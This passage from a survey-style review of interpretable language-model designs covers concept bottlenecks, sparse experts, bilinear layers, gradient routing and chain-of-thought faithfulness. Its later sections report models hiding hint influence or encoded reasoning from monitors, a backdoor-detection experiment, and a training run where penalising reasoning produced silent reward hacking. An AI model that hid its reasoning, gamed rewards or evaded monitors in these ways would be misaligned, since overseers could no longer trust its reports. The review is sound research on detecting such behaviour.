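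In a test on a smaller model, letting the probability fall to zero during pretraining reduced known concept alignment from about 3.7 to 2.6 but did not change benchmark results.

### What the concepts cost

In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) called interpretability a "fixed tax", meaning a small overhead that stays constant as the model grows. Madsen and colleagues tested this with four families of model: an ordinary left-to-right transformer and a diffusion transformer, each with and without the concept heads.

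For each family they trained models of several sizes at each of four compute budgets and estimated the best size and lowest loss for each budget. They then fitted power laws, in which the best size and the loss are proportional to compute raised to some exponent. They also used a second formula to estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The brackets show 90% intervals:

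| Family | Exponent for best size | Exponent for loss | Loss at unlimited scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.686 or 0.503 | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

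The paper gives two conflicting values for the best size of diffusion models with concepts.

An exponent of −0.060 means that ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 13%, while −0.070 means about 15%. The models with concepts improved faster with compute, and the intervals for the exponents don't overlap. If concepts added only a fixed percentage to the loss, the exponents would be the same with and without them.

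Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the fixed concept list. The concept heads account for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling, so the list puts small models at a disadvantage that shrinks with size. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that large models are affected less, but also that results from small models can't establish how much of the added loss will remain. The estimates for unlimited scale are also inconclusive. Taken literally, they imply that concepts eventually lower the loss, but the intervals with and without concepts overlap, and the one for diffusion with concepts runs from 0.14 to 2.47.

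The small runs with concepts covered only a 31-fold range of compute, and Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. The second formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. That difference of 0.11 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) means Steerling gave the right token roughly 10% less probability than predicted. A plain power law missed by 0.47. The second formula's prediction was good for such a long extrapolation, but it doesn't show how much the concepts worsen performance. To measure that, Guide Labs would have needed an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, and the paper doesn't report one.

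It compares Steerling with six other open models instead, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling averaged 51.6% across seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for the others, a relative gap of about 11%. It beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but was well behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The models also differ in their training data, and all are far weaker than the best models of 2026.

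The "within about 10%" figure applies only to the base model. The version that Guide Labs trained to follow instructions averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about 26% below the 45.4% average for five similar models. Routing predictions through concepts may not be the reason, since the other models had more training and different data.

### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues also report that their four measures of interpretability improve as compute increases. The small models showed this trend, but two of the measures are hard to interpret.

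Steerling's concept loss was 0.002. But each chunk has only a handful of the 33,732 labels, and if it has eight, a model that gives every concept the same tiny probability also scores about 0.002. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text.

The other is the independence loss, where lower is better. Steerling's was 1.55, which the paper presents as better than expected because a formula based on compute alone predicted 2.16. But the result was worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second formula, which used model size and the amount of text separately and fitted the small models more closely.

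### What went wrong in pretraining

Pretraining Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens took about three weeks on 320 chips. The model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, peaked about halfway through and then fell by roughly a quarter. Guide Labs traces the drop to a schedule that masked an increasing share of the text, eventually around 80%. In small tests, the schedule had performed slightly better than masking at a constant average rate.

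The known and unknown concepts also became entangled. The independence loss was low for most of the run but rose sharply in the final third. By then the model had little visible text, and teacher forcing was supplying fewer correct concepts. This problem had not appeared in the small tests either.

Steering worked less well than its designers had hoped. To steer towards a concept, a program adds the concept's direction to the hidden states in several layers. An earlier test by Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, had looked encouraging. On a scale from 0 to 2, steering raised a combined score for concept and text quality from 0.029 to 0.997. But the only comparison was with no steering at all. The later tests included a prompt that simply named and described the concept:

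| Model and method | Concept present | Text quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but produced worse text. For about a third of concepts, the known head never responded, however strongly the program added their direction. This can happen because the model learns separate weights for detecting and expressing a concept, so adding the direction that expresses "tenancy law" does not necessarily activate its detector.

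### Repairs in mid-training

Guide Labs then trained Steerling on another 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code. During this mid-training stage, the company returned to uniformly random masking rates and gradually ended teacher forcing. It also removed more of the residual at random, limited the number of active concepts and added a penalty on correlations between the residual and the known concepts.

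The program also included four short phases of steering training. In these phases, it added a concept's direction at tokens that express the concept, then trained the known head to detect the concept and the model to choose related words. In a separate 10-billion-token comparison, these phases raised the combined steering score from 1.088 to 1.189 and barely changed benchmark results.

After the full mid-training run, MMLU had risen by 17 percentage points to 46.4%, and the score on a set of school maths problems from 14.0% to 44.4%. The independence loss fell from 1.91 to 1.55. Steering reached 1.148, close to the earlier score for prompting. But that prompting score came from the pretrained model, and the improved model might also respond better to prompts, so it isn't clear that steering now works as well as prompting.

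Teaching the model to follow instructions undid some of the repair. The independence loss rose to 2.86, higher than at the end of pretraining, although known concept alignment improved slightly, to 3.81. Guide Labs suspects that concepts differ more between questions and answers than between neighbouring chunks of ordinary text.

### How much the labelled concepts explain

Guide Labs measures how much of a prediction the concepts account for with a score called concept contribution:

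(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

Each term is the absolute value of that part's total contribution to the logit. In the "lease" example, the score is (2.5 + 1.0) / 4.0 = 0.875. Steerling's average score after mid-training was 0.876.

The 87.6% score counts unlabelled concepts as well as named ones, and the paper doesn't report the named share separately, so we can't tell how much of the model's predictions named concepts explain. A known contribution of 0.5 and an unknown contribution of 3.0 would also give the example a score of 0.875. In one test on a smaller model, giving the unknown head a simpler set of directions lowered the score from about 0.90 to 0.80, so the unlabelled concepts do affect it. After training, someone has to work out what the unlabelled concepts mean, as with the latents of an SAE.

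Ignoring signs can also make the score misleadingly high. If the known concepts add 5 to a logit, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the final logit is 1. The concepts cancel out, so the final logit comes entirely from the residual, yet the score is 10/11, or 0.91.

A model with no residual would always score 1. The design that Ismail and colleagues described in 2025 had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through the concepts. But when Guide Labs trained a smaller model without a residual, the loss was clearly worse throughout. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, levelled off at around 31% instead of 36%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance, and Guide Labs kept the residual.

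The release announcement, however, reports that deleting the residual from the finished Steerling had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both results can be right, because the smaller model was trained without a residual, while Steerling was trained with one that was partly removed at random. Guide Labs' software documentation calls the residual a "small correction term", which fits its role in the finished model better than its role in training.

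### What the design guarantees

Madsen and colleagues define an inherently interpretable model as one whose training makes its explanations meet five conditions:

- **Nativeness:** the concept is part of the computation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts the effect of changing the concept to within a set tolerance.
- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for that kind of change.
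- **Interpretation:** the concept's written description is accurate.
- **Coverage:** the concepts account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

At Steerling's output, the first two conditions follow from arithmetic. Removing "tenancy law" lowers the logit of "lease" by 2.7, as the explanation predicts. This covers only the last step of the computation. If someone adds the same direction in an earlier layer, as in the steering tests, the effect first passes through the rest of the transformer, so the arithmetic no longer predicts it exactly.

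The 32-layer transformer itself is as opaque as any other. The breakdown shows that "tenancy law" was active, but not how the model identified the subject or determined what to write about it. For 36 + 59, the breakdown might list a concept like "arithmetic" without showing how the model computed either digit of the answer.

Topics are also limited in explaining why a model chooses one word over another. Each concept has a fixed direction, so at full strength "tenancy law" adds 3 to the logit of "lease" in every text. Likewise, a concept such as "European capitals" would always raise the logit of "Paris" by one fixed amount and that of "Rome" by another. For a question about France, something else must favour "Paris", such as a narrower concept, an unlabelled one or the residual. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that most of their concepts describe the content of text, and they expect later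 work to improve on the list.

Steerling offers two other kinds of explanation, both with weaker guarantees. The first scores each word of the prompt using Integrated Gradients, with the mask as the baseline. The mask is a better baseline than an arbitrary one because the model learned what it means during training. But the method also evaluates blends of a mask and a word, which don't occur in training. The earlier theorem about complete, linear attribution methods also applies to these scores. The second kind of explanation retrieves training passages that resemble the model's output. Guide Labs states that this similarity doesn't show that the passages caused the output.

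### The objection to training on explanations

A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool people use to inspect it. The model might learn to pass inspection while making its decisions in ways the tool doesn't detect.

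Nativeness and agreement answer the strongest version of this objection. Steerling's concepts causally affect its output because the model adds their contributions to every logit. Steering experiments provide some support, since adding a concept's direction usually makes the text express that concept.

But a concept can affect the output and still have a misleading name. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The breakdown would correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but the label would leave out part of the reason for it. The paper treats this leakage as a failure of the interpretation condition. Its losses and teacher forcing are meant to prevent leakage, but none of its four measures tests for it directly. For instance, known concept alignment checks whether a "sports" concept promotes words related to sports, not whether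 its activation also depends on gender.

The explanation can also be accurate but leave out what matters. Suppose a model favours landlords whenever it advises on a lease. The active known concepts might correctly include "tenancy law" while an unlabelled concept or the residual encodes the preference. The concept loss wouldn't penalise this, because the labels describe what a text is about, not why the model recommends something.

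The severity of the problem depends on what training rewards. Steerling's concept loss rewards the model for detecting a concept when the label says it is present, so the model gains nothing by hiding it. That would change if a developer penalised the model whenever a concept such as "deception" became active. The model could then lower the penalty either by deceiving less or by moving the same information into the residual. Penalties on written reasoning create a similar choice. Madsen and colleagues suggest that future training could reward a model based on which concepts it uses to make decisions, which would make the problem much more serious than it is for Steerling today.

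Guide Labs has released Steerling's weights, so outside researchers can look for leakage and hidden preferences in the model. The initial release didn't include the training code, which would make it harder for them to test whether a different penalty or schedule would have prevented any problems they found.

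## Other ways to build structure into a network

Sparse weights and named concepts are two of many ways to constrain a network. In their 2026 survey, Gao and colleagues (a different Gao from the one at OpenAI) group designs for interpretable language models under five principles:

- **Functional transparency:** each operation has a clear mathematical meaning, as in an additive model.
- **Concept alignment:** internal values stand for human concepts, as in a concept bottleneck.
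- **Representational decomposability:** the hidden state splits into parts that people can examine and change separately.
- **Explicit modularisation:** a router sends each input to a few of many separate modules.
- **Latent sparsity:** training pushes most weights or activations towards zero.

The Backpack language model is an example of the third principle. It gives each word several fixed vectors for its senses and bases its prediction on a weighted sum of these vectors. A person can change one sense of a word by editing one vector, but a sum of fixed senses may not capture meanings that depend on how words combine.

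The categories overlap, and researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale. Five designs show how much the readable part can differ:

| Design | What a person can read | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Competing neurons (SoLU) | Single neurons | Up to 50 billion parameters |
| Sparse experts | Neurons, and to some extent modules | Tens of billions of parameters |
| Bilinear layers | The weights of one layer | Hundreds of millions of parameters |
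| Gradient routing | Where a kind of knowledge is stored | Hundreds of millions of parameters |
| Transformer programs | The whole algorithm | Small networks for narrow tasks |

### Neurons that compete

In an ordinary MLP, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried making neurons compete instead. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each activation by its share of a total:

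SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + …)

Suppose a layer has four neurons. A feature that uses only one of them, with activations (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A feature spread over all four, (2, 2, 2, 2), starts with the same length but becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter of its original length. This favors representing each important feature with its own neuron.

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The Anthropic team recovered the loss by adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations to a standard size, after SoLU. Models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters then performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size, give or take 5%.

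To measure interpretability, team members spent a minute or two on each of 60 neurons per model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They looked for one rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, they found such a rule for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%.

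But LayerNorm also undid part of the constraint. If SoLU makes every activation ten times smaller, LayerNorm makes them all ten times larger again. The total that SoLU divides by therefore cancels out, and the model gives the same outputs as one that uses xᵢ × e^(xᵢ), where each neuron's activation doesn't depend on the others. That function still amplifies large activations more than small ones, but a feature can be spread over many neurons as small activations that LayerNorm later enlarges. Anyone looking only at the activations before LayerNorm could easily miss it.

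The team found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One member sorted about a thousand of its firings and found that, after LayerNorm, the weak ones were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and not blinded, but it fits the drop in performance without LayerNorm, which suggests that the models depended on the spread-out features.

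Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their interpretability test because it examined only strong neuron firings, which SoLU makes cleaner. A neuron with one meaning when it fires strongly may have others when it fires weakly.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) joined parts of SoLU models to parts of ordinary ones and found differences that did not show up in the models' scores on standard tasks. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that constraining one layer may not remove the pressure toward superposition, and gives this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for instance with sparse weights.

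### Experts that specialise

A mixture-of-experts model already has separate modules. The output of each expert layer is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

where Eᵢ is an expert and the router sets gᵢ to zero for all but a few of them. Developers use this design to save computation, but it would also help interpretability if each expert had one recognisable job.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether each expert covers a single subject. For each expert in one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they found the 20 SAE latents that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted descriptions of the latents into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered a single subject, its latents would all fall into one group. On average, each expert's latents fell into 11.3 groups, compared with about 16.6 if they had been assigned at random.

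Superposition therefore seems to reappear at the level of whole experts. Lasy and colleagues give two possible reasons. First, unrelated features rarely occur together, so they interfere less when they share an expert. Second, training usually rewards the router for using all experts about equally, so if a batch of text is mostly about medicine, the router has to spread the medical tokens over many experts.

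Routing can still be partly explained. Descriptions that combined several latents scored 0.49 at predicting when an expert would be active, while descriptions based on the tokens the expert receives scored 0.30.

The neurons inside experts look more promising. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) studied 12 models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code. For each concept, they searched every layer for the single neuron that detected it best. These neurons generally detected concepts better in experts than in dense models. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, did better on this measure than a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Neurons also did better in models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time.

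This comparison somewhat favours the experts, because it tested each one only on the tokens the router had sent it. The router had already done some of the sorting, which can make neurons look more selective than they are.

Herbst and colleagues also describe whole experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents. This seems to conflict with the 11 groups of meanings, but Herbst and colleagues labelled experts using passages in which the experts were highly active, while Lasy and colleagues studied what predicts an expert's selection. An expert could have one strong effect and many weaker ones. Examining only the strong effect would then make the expert seem simpler than it is, as with SoLU.

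Some researchers have redesigned the experts to be easier to interpret. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) started by scoring how well single neurons detected facts about the board in eight-layer models trained on records of chess games. A model with a very wide MLP scored 0.53, compared with 0.45 for an SAE attached to a narrower model, at a similar total size. Making fewer neurons active usually raised the score too, though the sparsest models didn't always score best.

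A mixture of experts is mathematically the same as one very wide MLP in which most neurons are off, so the team built on that. Their design, MoE-X, uses ReLUs inside the experts and a router that prefers experts with few active neurons. Computing every expert's activations to count them would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the number as

D × Φ(μ/σ)

where D is the number of neurons in the expert, μ and σ are the estimated mean and spread of their inputs, and Φ(a) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a. For an expert with 1,000 neurons, a ratio of −1 predicts about 159 active neurons and a ratio of 0 predicts 500, so the router favours the first. MoE-X predicted text better than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and scored higher than SAEs for interpretability. Matching GPT-2 is a modest standard in 2026, so this doesn't show what the design would cost a leading model.

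Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, goes further and shrinks each expert to a single neuron with no non-linear function:

output = the sum of gᵢ × (wᵢⁱⁿ · z) × wᵢᵒᵘᵗ over the chosen neurons

Here z is the layer's input. The router chooses eight neurons in each of several parallel channels, and the layer then only multiplies and adds. Putting the non-linear function back made predictions worse. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, the design was competitive with ordinary MLPs and larger experts for the same number of arithmetic operations. Current chips may take longer to carry out those operations, however.

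The interpretability test used a much smaller, four-layer model trained on children's stories. The router selected similar neurons for "dog" and other animals, but its selection for "wore" had no close match. Schug then took prompts such as "The turtle was" and substituted the neurons the router selected for a different noun. This moved the model's answer part of the way towards the other noun's adjective, so the selection of neurons affects what the model recalls.

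In this design, the calculation for each token is simple once the neurons are known, but a person still has to explain why the router chose those few neurons out of a very large number.

### Weights that people can analyse directly

Researchers usually study neurons by running text through a model, so they can miss any behaviour that their text doesn't trigger. Bilinear layers let them work from the weights instead. In the gated MLPs of many language models, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a non-linear function. A bilinear layer leaves out the non-linear function:

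g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. Any output of the layer is then a weighted sum of products of two inputs. A standard method from linear algebra, eigendecomposition, rewrites it exactly as

output = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each v is a direction in the input, and its λ shows how strongly that direction raises or lowers the output. If only a few λs are large, a person can ignore the rest and still approximate the output well.

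For example, suppose n is 1 after a word like "not" and b is 1 when the model expects a negative word. A layer can detect the combination by computing

n × b = ¼(n + b)² − ¼(n − b)²

If only one of them is 1, the two terms cancel. If both are, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found a circuit much like this in a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The circuit reverses the sentiment of the model's prediction after a negation. One λ was 0.62, another was −0.66, and the others were much closer to zero. Those two terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the activation of the circuit's output feature, and 0.76 when the activation was large.

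The team picked this circuit because it was clear, but the pattern was common. In three models of up to 335 million parameters, two directions were enough to reach a correlation above 0.75 for most of the features studied. These features came from SAEs, so the method shows how a layer combines features but depends on a post hoc tool to find them. The directions may also mix several meanings.

Bilinear layers reduce capability only slightly. With the same training data, a 30-million-parameter model had a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, a popular gated MLP. With the same training time, the losses were almost identical because the bilinear layer is slightly faster. Logan Riggs later trained 500-million-parameter models that also used bilinear attention. In the forum post *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs reports that these models needed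 about 4% more data to match an ordinary transformer, but allows for anything from 15% worse to 10% better.

Analysing a model's weights could help to find backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a secret trigger. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) develops a similarity score for models made entirely of bilinear parts. The score equals 1 only if the two models compute the same function, apart from a positive scale factor. Rearranging a model's neurons doesn't change the score.

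They trained a one-layer model to read house numbers, then taught it to answer "9" whenever a photograph contained a small black diamond. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on normal test images stayed at 81%. The team measured how sharply each method separated versions of the model from before and after the change:

| Comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
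| Direct comparison of the weights | 0.15 |
| New score, whole model | 0.24 |
| New score, weights for the answer "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

The last method did best, but an auditor could use it only if they already knew the trigger. The new score needs no images, but it needs an earlier, clean version of the model for comparison. It is also more reliable at detecting that something has changed than at identifying the parts responsible. The team also applied it to a two-layer language model, but this kind of calculation doesn't work on most leading models because they contain other non-linear functions.

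### Assigning data to parts of a network

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a developer decide which weights each example may change. The network computes its output as usual, but the training program multiplies each update by a mask:

change in w = −η × m(x, w) × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

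Here η is the step size, and m(x, w) is 1 if example x may change weight w and 0 if it may not. A developer could keep knowledge of biology in one place by reserving some neurons and letting biology texts update only those. Deleting these neurons afterwards should remove the knowledge.

Developers can't label every relevant sentence, but the method tolerates some missing labels. Once the reserved neurons help to predict biology, they also lower the loss on unlabelled biology texts. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less biology from those texts. In one of the 2024 experiments, the team routed only the token "California" to a single number in the hidden state, and that number also came to promote related words, such as the names of other states.

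Igor Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested an improved version in 2025 on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They routed biology knowledge to reserved weights, then removed those weights. When some of the labels were wrong, this gave a better trade-off between removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge than excluding the articles labelled as biology from training. Removing the weights also reduces the finished model's capacity.

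A model that seems to have lost its biology knowledge might still hold it in a less visible form, as the SoLU models did with their spread-out features. Retraining can test for this, because hidden knowledge should return after a little training. The 2025 model needed seven times as many training steps to recover its biology knowledge as a model treated with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training. This suggests that routing had kept much of the knowledge out of the remaining weights.

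Gradient routing shows only where a network stores knowledge. The reserved neurons can be as hard to interpret as any others, and developers have to choose the categories before training. A developer who didn't choose deception as a category couldn't use the method to find where the model represents it.

### Transformers that become programs

Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen came closest to a readable algorithm in 2023 with Transformer Programs, small transformers that a converter can turn into ordinary Python code after training. The code does the same thing as the network, so a programmer can run it line by line and look for mistakes with standard tools.

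This works because the design restricts every part of the transformer to operations that are easy to write as code:

1. The hidden state consists of separate variables, each of which takes one of a fixed set of values. No two variables share a dimension, which rules out superposition between them.
2. Each attention head reads particular variables and writes its result to a new one.
3. A head decides where to attend using a table that matches each value at the current position with a value to look for elsewhere.
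4. The MLPs also become lookup tables.

For example, to reverse a list of five items, a head's table could match position 1 with position 5, position 2 with position 4, and so on. The head would then copy the item at the matched position.

Training begins with probabilities over the possible choices and gradually makes them more decisive, until each part has settled on one.

The team tried this on seven small problems, including reversing and sorting short lists, counting repeated items and checking whether brackets match. The programs were more than 99% accurate on five of them, but only about 76% accurate at ranking items by how often they occur. Accuracy on the list problems fell when the inputs became longer or more varied. The team also trained programs to classify sentences and to find names of people and places in text. Nobody has produced a capable general-purpose language model this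 way.

Lookup tables are one obstacle to scaling up. A table that combines two variables with 8 possible values each has 64 entries. If each variable could hold any word from a vocabulary of 30,000, the table would have 900 million entries. Even for small problems, the code can be long enough that a person needs time to work out what it does, as with a large decision tree.

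## Written reasoning as a built-in explanation

Transformer Programs give people a whole algorithm to read, but only for narrow tasks. The most capable language models are reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to solve problems in steps. Before they answer, these models write readable text called a chain of thought. Developers adopted it to make answers more accurate, not as an explanation.

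### How the text takes part in the computation

A transformer produces each token in one pass through its layers, and within a pass information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A 40-layer model can therefore do at most 40 sequential layers of computation before it outputs a token. That token then becomes part of the input, so the next pass can build on it. With 100 tokens of reasoning, the longest possible sequence grows from 40 layers to about 4,000. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the text to a scratchpad for a hard maths problem.

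Changing a model's written reasoning can change its answer, because later tokens depend on that text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting sentences into models' reasoning. One was an instruction to leave Einstein out of the answer because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. The insertions influenced the answers, but the models tended not to disclose their influence.

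However, every pass can also use the prompt directly, so information can affect the answer without going through the written reasoning. Suppose a lender's reasoning model writes about an applicant's debt and then refuses the loan. The applicant's postcode may also have lowered the logit for "approve" without appearing in the written reasoning. This direct route resembles the residual channel in a concept bottleneck, except that the reasoning model provides no measure of how much information passes through it.

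### Readable, faithful and useful text

Written reasoning is readable if a person can follow it, and faithful if it matches what led to the answer. The reasoning given for the refusal above is readable but unfaithful, because it leaves out the postcode. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt have shown that models can even hide encoded reasoning steps in ordinary-looking prose.

Written reasoning can also help people spot a problem even when it isn't a complete account. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read a stronger model's reasoning during training on coding tasks and look for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. GPT-4o caught this much more reliably when it read the reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, because the model often wrote out its plan to cheat.

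OpenAI calls this kind of usefulness monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability* measures it by multiplying the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

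Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, did this with questions from MMLU, the test of general knowledge. A judge model counted a response only if it described the hint's effect on the answer. Repeating the hint wasn't enough. The table shows how often models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers:

| Hint | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
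|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for the answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer presented as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model built from the same base as R1, acknowledged the professor 7% of the time. When the user asked "Are you sure?", almost no model gave the question as its reason for switching answers. The models changed 1–5% of their answers even without hints, so some switches were unrelated to the hints, but too few to explain such low rates of acknowledgment.

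Another 2025 study, by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of those that influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six categories on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at a temperature of zero. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, required the reasoning to depend on the hint, while a second method accepted any matching keyword before it consulted other judges:

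| Model | Keywords, then other judges | Main judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Model size explained little of the variation, and the kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

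DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%, 59% and 75% in three studies, so none of these figures is a fixed property of the model. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, and the judges used different standards. For the professor hint, the keyword method gave 97.3% and the main judge 53.9%, which suggests models often mentioned the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for their answer.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user sees. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers mentioned the hint. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint's influence.

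Researchers disagree about what these rates prove. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can omit a hint without being unfaithful, because a network's computation is spread over many parts and no step-by-step account could include everything. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) also points to this distributed processing, but concludes that the text and the computation diverge systematically, for instance when something in the prompt biases the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts without planted hints, though in a fairly low percentage of responses. In some of these, a model relied on a step that it called illogical when asked separately.

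A professor's opinion is also a hint that a model can easily use without writing anything. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR recommends treating the text as a tool that a model uses for memory and planning, not as a story about its thinking. METR tested clues that a model could use only by working through them in writing. According to its *June-August 2025 progress report*, the reasoning then almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model was using the clue. So the low rates for simple hints don't show that a model could carry out a complicated plan without writing about it.

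### The penalty on Gemini's reasoning

In October 2026, Google published an account of a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. No production model came from the run.

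During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement, although its behaviour probably got worse.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while open ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Hacking vocabulary fell much more, so the model may also have discussed its remaining open shortcuts more briefly or in milder words.

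Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning. In that run, the amount of hacking-related text stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although it comes from a single comparison.

A made-up example shows why training can have this effect. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.6 and a hack earns 1, and the developer subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions hacking. An open hack now earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt. But a silent hack still earns 1, because the penalty applies only to mentioning the hack, and once the model produces a silent hack, training makes more of them likely.

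Clean reasoning then becomes weaker evidence of honest work. Suppose one solution in five is a hack and honest solutions never mention hacking. A solution with clean reasoning would have a 2.7% chance of being a hack at the initial rate of silent hacks in Google's run, and an 8.3% chance at the final rate. OpenAI's researchers found the same problem in 2025, when a model penalised for its reasoning learned to hide its intent and kept hacking.

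### Leaving the reasoning alone

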